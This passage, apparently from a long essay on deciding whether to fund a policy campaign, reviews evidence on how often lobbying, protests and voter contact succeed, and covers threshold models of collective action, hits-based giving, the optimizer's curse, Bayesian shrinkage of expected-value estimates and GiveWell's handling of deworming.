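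Campaigners themselves report higher success rates. *Goals, Strategies, Tactics, People and Money* (Porter Magee, 2020) reports the results of 50CAN, a network of American education campaigns that Porter Magee founded and runs. Between 2011 and 2019, 50CAN ran 274 campaigns in 17 states and won 134 of them, or 49%. It achieved 56% of its small goals, such as free exams for low-income students, and 22% of its large ones, such as rebuilding a state's system of school funding.

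| Record | What it counts | Share that succeeded or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Kang | 538 energy policies in bills, over two years | 8% |
| Baumgartner and colleagues | 98 issues with active lobbying, after two years | 31% (17% significantly) |
| Baumgartner and colleagues | The same issues, after four years | 41% (28% significantly) |
| Porter Magee | 274 education campaigns by one network | 49% (22% for large goals) |

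50CAN's teams wrote down in advance what would count as a victory, which makes it harder to redefine success later. But they chose their own goals, and the network's national staff did the scoring. In Porter Magee's comparison of tactics, campaigns that used grassroots organising had a win rate 13 percentage points above average. Only about 70 campaigns used it, so luck alone would typically move their win rate by 6 points in either direction. Teams may also have chosen it where a goal already had local support.

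So a campaigner could accurately quote a base rate of 8% or 49%. The foundation's law has active supporters and would have a large effect, so the closest match is the rate of significant change on lobbied issues, which was 17% after two years and 28% after four. By that standard, a 30% chance is a little optimistic.

The US president's position changes these odds more than anything else Baumgartner and colleagues measured. The administration actively pushed for change on 12 issues, and significant change followed within two years on seven of them. It actively defended existing policy on 18, and significant change followed on one. These are small numbers, and presidents may prefer to back proposals that already look likely to pass. Even so, a campaigner who knows where the government stands can estimate the chance of success better than by using the overall average.

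Little else helped to predict success, and the researchers call the search for a single factor that predicts policy change "a fool's errand". Change was about as common on partisan issues as on non-partisan ones, and media attention made no clear difference. The researchers also built a statistical model of success for those seeking change, based on their resources, allies, opponents and reported obstacles. The model's fit was 0.11 after two years and 0.04 after four, where zero means it predicts no better than the overall rate.

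### Who deserves the credit

Even an accurate record of victories doesn't show who caused them. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the political scientist Steven Teles and the policy writer Mark Schmitt illustrate this problem with two similar American campaigns. Supporters of health care reform spent decades and hundreds of millions of dollars on research, coalitions and local organising, and Congress passed a reform in 2010. Supporters of a limit on carbon emissions with tradable permits also had money, business allies and a long public campaign, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck.

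They believe most advocacy ends like the climate campaign, with even well-funded efforts missing their more modest goals. This is an informed judgement, not a count, but it fits the evidence from Washington. When a campaign does succeed, several groups usually claim to have been decisive, and others copy whichever tactic gets the praise. The tactic may then stop working because opponents learn to counter it. Flooding Congress with phone calls once showed that an issue had mass support, but became nearly useless when everyone did it.

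A tally of wins and losses can also miss what happens later. Teles and Schmitt note that campaigners failed to add an Equal Rights Amendment to the US constitution but won much of what they wanted through the courts. Conversely, Congress passed a celebrated tax reform in 1986 and then gradually undid it. A base rate measured two or four years after a campaign starts would count the amendment campaign as a failure and the tax reform as a success.

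### What lobbying money buys

The side with more lobbyists, donations and funds won only half the time, according to a report on *Lobbying and Policy Change* in UNC Endeavors, a university magazine. In their own synopsis, Baumgartner and colleagues say that resources explain under 5% of the difference between success and failure.

Money may still have an effect. A strong push for change tends to bring out strong opponents, so the two sides often cancel each other out. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance in resources. Change came on five of the 12 issues where the side seeking it was much richer, and on one of the seven where the defenders were much richer. In the researchers' model, moving a challenger from the poorest fifth to the richest fifth, relative to its opponents, raised its chance of some success within two years from 17% to 32%, but the advantage had vanished after four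 years. The two-year figure may overstate money's effect, since donors and allies may join a cause when it starts to look winnable.

Kang tried to separate the effect of money from this kind of selection. Lobbying reports list a group's total spending but not its spending on each policy, so Kang built a model in which four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewable energy) each spend on a policy until another dollar would bring no more than a dollar of expected benefit. Kang then used the model to estimate how much spending must change a policy's chances of passing to explain what the coalitions did and which policies passed.

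Lobbying changed the average policy's chance of enactment by only an estimated 0.05 percentage points. If no other group lobbied, one coalition would have to spend at least $3 million to change a policy's chance by 1.2 points. Yet the average return on lobbying was between 137% and 152%, because a typical policy was worth more than $500 million to a coalition. A 1.2-point rise in the chance of gaining $500 million has an expected value of $6 million.

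These figures weaken the case for the foundation's campaign. If the effect is proportional to spending, $2 million raises the chance of success by at most 0.8 percentage points. For a law worth $100 million, that is an expected gain of at most $800,000, compared with $2 million from the sure option. The law would have to be worth at least $250 million for the campaign to match the sure option. However, Kang studied one industry in one Congress, and the results depend on companies behaving as the model assumes. In *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment*, Kang adds that campaigning might keep some policies off the agenda, and that lobbying's effect on the content of bills still needs study. The model covers only whether existing proposals pass, so it cannot detect either effect.

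Lobbying on a single major bill can matter much more. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated in *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (2019) that lobbying cut a 2009 US climate bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%. Big Think's article on the research, *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*, reports that companies that expected to lose money from the bill lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain. The drop of 13 percentage points is 260 times Kang's average effect, but both estimates can be right because the bill attracted far more lobbying than a typical energy proposal.

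### Rallies and the weather

The effect of a protest is hard to measure because large crowds tend to gather where many people already agree with them, so a later vote for the protesters' side may have nothing to do with the rally. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) used rain to get around this problem. They studied the first large national rallies of the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and federal spending, held on 15 April 2009. Rain keeps some people at home, so if two counties are otherwise alike and it rains on only one, a later difference in votes may be due to the size of the crowd.

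The researchers compared 2,758 counties, adjusting for how likely rain was in each at that time of year. In the 2010 elections to the House of Representatives, an average of 15% of the population voted Republican, and the share was about one percentage point higher where it had stayed dry. Democratic votes barely changed. The researchers calculated that each extra protester brought about 12 extra Republican votes, for a national total of between 3.2 and 5.8 million. Members of Congress from dry districts also took the conservative side on roughly one more of the 24 votes that a conservative group scored in 2010.

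Even on the researchers' own assumptions, these figures are uncertain. The margin of error for votes per protester runs from about 4 to 21. Andrew Gelman raises a more basic objection in *When do protests affect policy?* (2017). Rain falls over whole regions at once, so neighbouring counties are not independent of each other. Gelman thinks the study has closer to 5 or 10 independent observations than 2,758. Simulations in *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) support this concern, showing that standard tests can find an effect where none exists in up to 99% of cases. Cooperman's *Randomization Inference with Rainfall Data* (2017) proposes using real weather from other dates to judge how large a chance result might be.

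Madestam and colleagues had already run a similar test, repeating their analysis with rain from other dates between 1980 and 2008. None of those dates produced a combined effect as large as the one for the day of the rallies. Rain on those dates was just as clustered, so the test is a good partial answer to Gelman.

Another weakness remains, because the method works only if rain affected the election solely through the number of protesters. Mellon's 2025 article, *Rain, rain, go away*, reviewed 289 studies that used weather like this and listed 194 ways weather might affect the results directly. According to Poliscidata's summary of the article, *Weather Instruments Under Threat*, direct effects of a plausible size would often be enough to overturn the published findings. Madestam and colleagues accept that good weather may have increased news coverage of the rallies, which could have won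 votes whatever the size of the crowd. Their evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that successful rallies helped the movement than for the figure of 12 votes per protester.

The Tea Party may also have been unusual. *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (2024), by the economists Amory Gethin and Vincent Pons, examined 14 American protest movements between 2017 and 2022. It compared opinion before and after each movement began, and in places with more and fewer protests. The protests led to a great deal of online activity, but only the Black Lives Matter protests after the murder of George Floyd in 2020 clearly changed political attitudes. Judging protest by the Tea Party or Black Lives Matter alone would therefore lead people to expect too much from future protests.

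### Persuading voters

Campaigns that contact voters one by one are easier to test, because researchers can have campaigners visit, call or write to a randomly chosen group of voters and leave a similar group alone. They then use a survey or the election result to see whether the contact changed voters' choices. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. Its best estimate of the average persuasive effect in American general elections was zero.

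The researchers found some exceptions. Contact could change minds when it came months before the election and its effect was measured straight away, but the effect faded before election day. Campaigns were also more persuasive in primaries and in votes on particular policies, where people can't simply follow their party. In a general election, a campaign could sometimes persuade people if a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign worked hard to identify voters who cared about it.

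The average effect of zero is on how people choose between candidates. Other experiments show that campaigns can get supporters to vote, and they can also change opinions on an issue. *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) tested doorstep conversations of about ten minutes in Miami, in which canvassers encouraged people to recall times when others had judged them for being different. The conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

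These results are compatible with a real effect from the Tea Party rallies. Gelman thinks, independently of the rainfall study, that protests mostly energise people who already agree, and that those people then write to politicians, run for office and argue with their friends. A foundation that tries to change a law by advertising to voters just before an election should expect much less impact than one that recruits and supports local activists.

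### Campaigns that backfire

A campaign can also make its goal less likely. During the 2008 presidential election, volunteers for Barack Obama canvassed voters in Wisconsin as part of an experiment with 56,000 people. Michael Bailey, Daniel Hopkins and Todd Rogers (2016) report in *Unresponsive and Unpersuasive* that the visits almost certainly did not increase support for Obama and may have reduced it. The visits also made people who seldom voted less willing to answer a later survey, so a campaign that judged its work by survey replies would have missed some of the people it had put off.

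Disruptive protest carries a larger risk. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), the social scientists Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments in which people read about or watched different kinds of protest. Participants gave less support to movements that used extreme methods, such as blocking roads or damaging property. Activists may still choose such methods because they attract publicity, but that publicity can fail to win people over.

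Outside the laboratory, the political scientist Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) compares Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. It estimates that nearby nonviolent protests raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. It also estimates that violent protests after Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968 moved 1.5% to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, and probably decided that year's presidential election. The 1968 estimate relies on rainfall, so Mellon's criticism applies to it too.

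Sometimes one group suffers the consequences of disruption while another benefits. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same people before and after (*Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, 2024). People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group.

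Early success has risks too. Teles and Schmitt warn that a small victory may alert opponents or let politicians feel that they have dealt with a problem. Suppose the foundation's campaign turns defeat into victory 6% of the time. If backlash rises so that the campaign turns victory into defeat 4% of the time instead of 2%, it adds only 2 points, which is no better than the sure option.

### Why small differences can decide everything

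In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how nearly identical crowds can behave in opposite ways. In his example, 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number.

The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 sees one rioter and joins in. That makes two, which is enough for the next person, and the process continues until all 100 are rioting. Now suppose the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead. The first person breaks a window, but nobody else is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The first crowd produces 100 rioters and the second produces one, although only one person's threshold differs.

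A journalist might describe the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as peaceful citizens with one troublemaker among them. The two crowds would have looked almost the same in an opinion poll taken beforehand, because their average thresholds are 49.5 and 49.51. Predicting the result requires knowing how the thresholds are distributed, especially at the low end.

Granovetter also showed that large jumps don't require evenly spaced thresholds. Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, only about four people end up rioting, but if it rises slightly above 12.2, nearly everyone does. A small increase in the spread of thresholds can therefore turn a minor disturbance into a mass movement, even if the average stays the same.

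People also have reasons to hide their thresholds. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran used this to explain the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. Under a dictatorship, people who dislike the government may praise it in public to avoid punishment, which Kuran calls preference falsification. Each then overestimates the government's support. If a few people lose their fear, their protest makes it safer for others to speak, and a government that looked secure can fall within weeks.

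The revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everybody, including those who took part. Kuran cites a survey, taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, that asked East Germans whether they had expected such a revolution a year earlier. Only 5% said yes, 18% said yes but not so quickly, and 76% said it had surprised them completely. Afterwards, people remembered many signs of discontent, and the revolution began to seem inevitable. Kuran thinks this impression is misleading, because people had kept quiet out of fear, so nobody could know how close the system was to collapse.

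The theory is limited as a guide to action because an observer can't tell from silence alone whether people are pretending to be loyal. Hidden discontent can explain a sudden revolution after it happens, but the theory is equally consistent with a lasting silence.

### Tipping points in the laboratory

Experimenters can create social tipping points when they control what people want. Damon Centola and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, recruited 194 people for ten online groups. In each round, paired members each chose a name for a face in a picture. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't, so each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people who always pushed a different name.

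These activists failed when they made up much less than a quarter of the group. When they reached about 25%, most of the others switched to the new name. In a group of 24, going from five activists (21%) to six (25%) could therefore change the outcome.

The 25% figure won't hold in every setting. Nobody in the experiment had any reason to prefer the old name except that others used it, and the activists never gave up or changed their minds. A campaign for a new law may need much more support, because it faces people who would lose money or status if the law passed.

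James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler (2021) made the conflict more realistic in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*. Participants earned more by matching what others did, but over time more of them came to prefer a new choice. Anyone who switched first would earn less, so a group could remain stuck with a norm that had become bad for its members, and many did. Helping participants understand that others would also benefit from change made them more likely to switch.

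The researchers' threshold model correctly predicted whether a group would abandon its norm 96% of the time. The model worked because the researchers had set the payoffs and knew the penalty for standing out. Nobody had that information in 1989. Social change can therefore follow fairly regular rules and still surprise everyone, because the facts those rules depend on are hidden.

### The 3.5% figure

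Activists often say that no government can survive if 3.5% of the population, or about 12 million people in the United States, takes part in protests against it. The claim comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which Chenoweth wrote with Maria Stephan, covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government or win independence for a territory. It reports that 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth later noticed that every campaign in the data with active participation above 3.5% at its peak had won.

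Chenoweth has since warned against treating the 3.5% figure as a rule, in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020). Further research found two uprisings that passed the threshold and failed, in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain from 2011. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached it. The figure comes from past campaigns in which few organisers were aiming for a particular number, and it might not hold if they were. It also concerns attempts to bring down governments or gain independence, so it gives no base rate for a campaign to change school funding or climate policy.

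A movement that can bring 3.5% of a country's population onto the streets usually has many more sympathisers at home, and perhaps some in the army and police. The size of the crowd may be partly a sign of that support. An organiser who reached 3.5% by some other means, such as paying for transport, might not get the same result.

Success rates also change over time. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reports that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded, well below the rate for the earlier period. One explanation is that governments have learned how to respond. A campaigner who relies on the older figure of 53% would overestimate the chance of success.

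### When unpredictability is a reason to try

Campaigners sometimes argue that because nobody can predict when change will come, it is always worth trying. Granovetter's model shows when this is right. In the crowd that produced a single rioter, one person has a threshold of 0, two have a threshold of 2, and the rest have thresholds from 3 to 99, one at each number. If an organiser persuades one person, chosen at random, to join with one fewer participant than they needed before, there is a 2% chance that this person had a threshold of 2, in which case everyone else joins the single rioter. The expected gain is about two participants, though the effort will probably achieve nothing.

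In another crowd, one person has a threshold of 0 and the other 99 have a threshold of 60. This crowd also produces one rioter and looks the same from outside. But lowering any one person's threshold from 60 to 59 changes nothing, so the expected gain is zero. If an organiser can't tell the two crowds apart and thinks that one quiet crowd in 50 is the first kind, the expected gain is 0.04 participants. The organiser still can't predict the outcome, but mostly because they don't know that the effort is hopeless.

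In the earlier chamber of 101 members, one persuaded member decides the vote only if the other 100 split evenly. If the best forecast is that 45 of them are in favour, and such forecasts are usually right to within one vote, the chance of an even split is below 1 in 100,000. If the forecasts are often wrong by five votes, the chance is about 5%, so greater uncertainty makes persuading that member far more valuable.

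Uncertainty has the opposite effect when the law is close to passing. If the forecast is 50 votes and usually right to within one vote, persuading one more member has about a 38% chance of deciding the result. If forecasts are often wrong by five votes, the chance falls to 8%. Uncertainty strengthens the case for trying when a campaign would otherwise expect to lose, and weakens it when the campaign knows the contest is close.

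Both calculations assume that the law will come to a vote, but most of the policies in Kang's data never did. Baumgartner and colleagues likewise found that many of their 98 issues were at the edge of the political agenda, with no evidence that they would ever get onto it. In such cases, uncertainty about how members would vote is of no use to a campaigner unless somebody can first get the bill out of committee.

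The foundation should therefore check what its 40% figure leaves out. For example, the figure might cover only campaigns for bills that reached a floor vote. If so, and this bill has only an even chance of reaching one whatever the foundation does, the average gain falls from 4 percentage points to 2, and the campaign is worth no more than the sure option. If the chance is lower still, the foundation should either spend the money elsewhere or campaign to get the bill out of committee.

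## How far can a rough estimate of expected value be trusted?

The foundation values its campaign at $4 million based on a guess that such campaigns work 40% of the time. Some large donors make grants based on guesses at least as rough, and expect many of the grants to fail. This can do a lot of good if the rare successes are big enough and the estimates used to find them aren't badly inflated.

### Funding projects that will probably fail

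In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, an American funder, called this approach "hits-based giving" and wrote that the funder would support work with more than a 90% chance of failing if its expected value was high enough. On this view, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 early deaths is no better than one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. A donor who makes ten of the risky grants has a 35% chance of preventing no deaths at all. With 50 grants, that chance falls to 0.5%, so a large funder can spread its risk in a way that a foundation with a single campaign cannot.

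Karnofsky's main evidence comes from history. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on crop yields in poor countries, which led to the Green Revolution, often credited with saving a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick alone funded crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors spent years trying to change the American legal profession without being able to predict whether they would succeed. One success on this scale could make up for many failures.

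These are famous cases, and people forget failures. Karnofsky accepts that this may bias the sample, but replies that each donor would have been on a short list of prominent philanthropists interested in the issue, so the examples don't come from a huge pool. But even a short list of donors may have made many grants that are now forgotten.

Karnofsky also compares hits-based giving to venture capital, in which investors back many young companies and make most of their profit from a few. Philanthropists may be even freer to take risks, because they don't need to make a profit or satisfy voters. But a foundation may never find out that it chose badly, whereas a venture fund's investors can see the money it loses. The comparison shows that a portfolio full of failures can do well overall, but not that any particular foundation's has.

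The approach also gives up some of the usual protections against bad choices. Open Philanthropy did not require strong evidence, expert agreement or a written case that would convince outsiders, because Karnofsky thought these requirements would exclude the best opportunities. It relied instead on staff who knew a field deeply and looked for important problems that other funders neglected.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, published a more cautious version of the argument in November 2025. *Hits-Based Giving* repeats the example of the 500 deaths but adds that the funder's models and intuitions are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic. It treats this as a practical reason to sometimes choose a safer grant, even when a riskier one has a higher estimated value. Staff now forecast each grant's chance of success and don't fund a project if they aren't sure what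 success would look like.

The article names successes and disappointments. Campaigns the funder supported persuaded more than 2,700 companies to pledge to stop using eggs from caged hens. Its grants also funded the protein design laboratory of David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024. But its grants for genetic technology against malaria have not yet saved lives, and its grantees never received most of the public money they sought for pandemic preparedness.

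### The record of policy philanthropy

In *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy*, Karnofsky asked several specialists, including the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Steven Teles, how often donors who try to change policy succeed, and whether that is often enough to justify the cost. He found many individual success stories but no systematic study of a large number of efforts. The most impressive stories were also the hardest to check, because they involved many groups working over decades.

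The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation spent about $700 million on reducing tobacco use in the United States. An evaluation for the foundation estimated that this work led to between 5.3 and 14.2 million fewer smokers. If the number was 10 million, the work cost about $70 for each person who quit or never started. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded, estimated that its top charity could add a year of life for about $80. Since smoking can take several years off a person's life, the tobacco campaign may have been a better use of money.

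Karnofsky had not checked these figures and offered them only to show what is at stake. The figures depend heavily on how much credit the foundation deserves. If only a tenth of those people avoided smoking because of its money, the cost rises to $700 each. Even a perfect estimate for one famous campaign would not show how many other campaigns failed.

Karnofsky nevertheless thought policy work was promising, partly because it attracts less money. Lobbying spending in the United States totaled about $3 billion a year, compared with about $30 billion for global health aid, so a donor could become a major funder with much less. But that may not be enough to win, since the richer side won only half the time in the Washington lobbying study described earlier.

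### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose a funder estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, the highest one is probably too high, because an error in a project's favour makes it more likely to be picked. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is too high by 0.85 on average.

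The curse gets worse as the number of options grows. With 30 options of equal value, the highest estimate will be about two standard deviations too high. If the foundation chose its campaign from 30 proposals, each really worth $2 million, and its estimates had a typical error of $1 million, the proposal with the highest estimate would appear to be worth about $4 million. That is what the foundation thinks its campaign is worth, but the campaign would really be no better than the sure option.

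The effect is smaller when some options really are better than others, but the original paper overstated the reduction. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a mistake in their simulation. If the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time. The average disappointment is still 0.54, compared with the 0.22 they first published.

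A funder can therefore pick the right project and still expect too much from it. This does little harm if all the options are equally uncertain and the funder only needs to rank them. It matters more when a funder compares rough estimates with reliable ones, because the rough ones have larger errors and are more likely to wrongly rank first. Hits-based funders are especially likely to have this problem, since the chance that an untested idea will change the world is very hard to estimate.

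### Correcting the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what people already know about similar options. A second team of statisticians published a similar method a year later, but its paper received only three citations in 20 years, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a member of that team.

Karnofsky applied the same idea to charity in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). One restaurant has three online reviews averaging 5 stars, and another has 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, deals with this problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all with the site's average score of 3.66. With the same adjustment, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

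For a charitable project, the equivalent of the imaginary reviews is a prior, meaning a belief about how valuable such projects usually are, formed before looking at the estimate. Suppose that both the prior and the estimate's error follow bell curves. The prior has mean m and standard deviation s, and the estimate is x, with an error whose standard deviation is e. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, then gives:

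corrected value = (m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

If projects have an average value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 10 with an error of 3 becomes (10/9) ÷ (1 + 1/9) = 1. The size of the correction depends on how reliable the estimate is:

| Estimate | Standard deviation of its error | Weight on the estimate | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 80% | 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 50% | 5 |
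| 10 | 3 | 10% | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1% | 0.1 |

The correction also sharply reduces larger estimates if their error grows too. An estimate of 100 with an error of 100 is worth only about 0.01 after the correction. Karnofsky used this result against people who argue that a project with an enormous possible benefit must be worth funding at any imaginable probability of success, a form of what philosophers call fanaticism.

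The correction could reverse the foundation's decision. Kang's estimates suggested that $2 million of lobbying adds at most 0.8 percentage points to a policy's chance of passing. Suppose the foundation therefore starts from a prior of 1 point, with a standard deviation of 1, and its own estimate of 4 points has a standard error of 2. The corrected estimate is 1.6 points, worth $1.6 million, which is less than the $2 million from the sure option. If the standard error is only 1 point, the corrected estimate is 2.5 points, worth $2.5 million, and the foundation should campaign.

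However, a bell curve is a questionable choice for hits-based giving, because under the prior in the table, fewer than one project in a hundred billion trillion would be worth 10 or more. Suppose that one project in 100 is a hit worth 10 and the rest are worth nothing. The average and standard deviation are almost the same as before, at 0.1 and 1. But a hit is about 260 times as likely as a failure to produce an estimate of 10 with an error of 3. That estimate raises the chance that the project is a hit from 1% to 72%, so its corrected value is 7.2, compared with 1 under the bell curve.

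The corrected value falls to 2.1 if only one project in 1,000 is a hit, and to 0.25 if only one in 10,000 is. So Karnofsky's 2011 warning and the 2016 argument can both be right only if large successes are more common than a bell curve implies. The trust a high estimate deserves depends heavily on how common such successes are, and Karnofsky could find no study that had measured this for policy work.

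Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse & wrong-way reductions* (2019) objects to the whole procedure, arguing that it is a mistake to turn all uncertainty into precise probabilities. Karnofsky partly agreed, and thought people could rarely make the adjustment reasonably with an explicit formula. It isn't clear, for instance, whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, other health charities or charities in general, and nobody knows the average for any of these groups. But a funder who makes no adjustment treats every estimate as perfectly reliable, which is a worse guess than most priors.

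### A bet on deworming

GiveWell has made this kind of correction for deworming charities, to which it has directed more than $163 million since 2010, according to Happier Lives Institute's *A can of worms*. These charities help give children pills that kill parasitic worms. The pills are so cheap that programmes usually treat every child in an area without first testing who is infected.

The case for deworming rests mainly on one experiment in 75 schools in Busia, Kenya, which the economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer studied in the late 1990s. Pupils at schools that started treatment earlier got an average of 2.4 more years of deworming than pupils at the other schools, and about ten years later they earned 15% more from work outside farming.

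The experiment wasn't properly randomised, because the charity running it listed the schools alphabetically and assigned them in turn to three groups. David Roodman, who checked the data for GiveWell's *Why I mostly believe in Worms* (2016), became more confident in the earnings result but less confident that it would hold elsewhere.

There were good reasons for doubt. GiveWell (2016) estimated that, even before floods made them worse, worm infections in the experiment were four to five times as high as in the places where its charities worked. Studies had also found little benefit to short-term health, which made it hard to explain how the pills could raise earnings a decade later. Most of GiveWell's staff thought deworming "more likely than not to have very little or no impact".

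GiveWell therefore counted only 1% to 2% of the effect found in the experiment, to account for both the chance that deworming has no long-term effect and the chance that the effect is real but much smaller today. Even so, GiveWell estimated that deworming did about 5 to 10 times as much good per dollar as giving cash to poor people.

At face value, then, the experiment implied that deworming was at least 250 times as good as cash. Whether deworming still beats cash depends on how much that result is discounted. If a 99% discount leaves it 5 to 10 times as good as cash, a 99.9% discount makes it no better than cash. No existing study can show which of those two discounts is right.

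GiveWell later explained its reasoning in more detail in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, where Cohen starts from a prior that deworming raised the Kenyan pupils' later incomes by about 1%. Follow-up surveys after roughly 10, 15 and 20 years put the increase at about 11% on average. GiveWell's corrected figure is 1.4%, so the experiment moved its estimate only about 4% of the way from the prior to the measured result. The formula above gives the same adjustment for a result whose error is about five times the prior's standard deviation.

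That figure was based on the assumption that the benefit lasts for 40 years of working life. Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* challenged this because the measured effect had shrunk from one survey to the next. GiveWell replied that the benefit might be fading, or might be constant and only appear to shrink because of chance and changes in how the surveys measured income. It gave equal weight to both possibilities and cut its estimate of deworming's value by 10%.

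Other critics doubt that mass deworming does much good. A 2019 review, *Mass deworming for improving health and cognition of children*, analysed data on 31,945 participants in 19 trials and found little effect on nutrition or cognitive development across whole populations. Kremer, Miguel and other defenders had argued in *Should the WHO withdraw support for mass deworming?* that such averages hide the benefit to infected children, who gain an estimated 0.3 kg in weight. The two sides' estimates of the average weight gain are now close. *A positive consequence of the COVID-19 pandemic* compares 0.11 kg from the sceptics with 0.13 kg from a more favourable review, though only the second figure is statistically distinguishable from zero.

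GiveWell's recommendation of deworming depends on whether it raises adult incomes, and weight gain can't show whether it does. The Happier Lives Institute looked instead for an effect on adult happiness and found no statistically significant one. It doesn't recommend deworming, though it accepts that its results don't prove the effect is zero.

GiveWell has since become less enthusiastic about deworming. It removed deworming programmes from its list of top charities in 2022, when it changed its criteria, though it said its view of one of them had not changed. By May 2025 deworming was no longer a high priority. GiveWell gave a final year of support to programmes in Kenya and part of Pakistan, and continued to support work in four Nigerian states (GiveWell, 2025), where it had earlier estimated that deworming was 11 to 15 times as good as giving cash. In Kenya the share of children with intestinal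 worms had fallen from about 32% to 6%, so further treatment there would prevent fewer infections.

GiveWell's doubts are now partly about staff time, because deworming grants are small but take a lot of work. It hasn't concluded that the original bet was a mistake. It had considered paying for a new experiment to test deworming's effect on earnings, but thought this would be very expensive and take more than ten years.

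### What record would count against a hits-based funder?

A hits-based funder can explain away any failure by saying it expected most projects to fail. If it can do this however many projects fail, no one can test its claim to be doing well.

One test is to count past successes. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Peter Hurford worried that a funder who chose badly would do no better than one who gave at random. Hurford proposed listing the biggest successes of the ten largest foundations between 1975 and 2000 and dividing their value by everything the foundations had spent. A result about as good as giving cash to poor people would have largely convinced Hurford of hits-based giving. A later plan was for two people to rank 40 grants without knowing who had made them. Hurford offered $1,500 for the work, then $2,000, but the project ended in August 2017 because most foundations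 had no public digital record of their grants.

The calculation is simple when successes are easy to see. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants of $1 million, each supposedly with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. It should expect about ten successes and 50,000 fewer deaths. If only two succeed, it has prevented 10,000 deaths, a fifth of what it could have achieved with grants certain to prevent 500 each. If the 10% figure is right, the chance of two or fewer successes is only about 0.2%, so that record would be strong evidence that the funder's estimates were too high.

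Policy campaigns are much harder to judge, because a funder can't see which victories it caused. The foundation's campaign raises its law's chance of passing from 30% to 34%. To have a good chance of detecting that difference by counting victories, a researcher would need about 2,100 such campaigns and 2,100 similar laws without campaigns. No funder will have a record that long, so funders can't tell from the number of laws passed whether campaigns like this one are worth the money.

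A shorter record would still reveal some of a funder's errors. If it forecasts a 10% chance of reaching a stated goal for each of 200 grants and ten or fewer succeed, its forecasts are almost certainly too optimistic. If other donors were ready to pay for its biggest successes, it deserves little credit for them. Outsiders could check both if the funder published its forecasts before the results came in, along with a full list of its grants and their costs. Coefficient Giving says its staff track their forecasts, but its article on hits-based giving doesn't report how accurate those forecasts have been or compare the value of its hits with its total spending.

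GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) shows the use and limits of such checks. It reviews about $10 million in grants to help Indian states deworm more children. Government figures suggest that the share of children treated rose from about 55% to 80% within three years. If the grants caused the whole increase, they were about 25 times as good as GiveWell's benchmark, but some of it would probably have happened anyway. GiveWell's best guess is 8 times, with a plausible range of 2 to 16. Although that best guess is below the 10 times it now usually requires, GiveWell would make the grants again.

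GiveWell admits that it should have paid for surveys before the work began, since without them it can't tell how much difference the grants made. The review also kept GiveWell's earlier assumptions about how much deworming raises incomes. GiveWell had attached four forecasts to a 2023 grant for the programme, all about where the charity would keep working and whether it would need more money. All four could come true even if deworming had no effect on what children later earn.

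## When is it better to find out more before acting?

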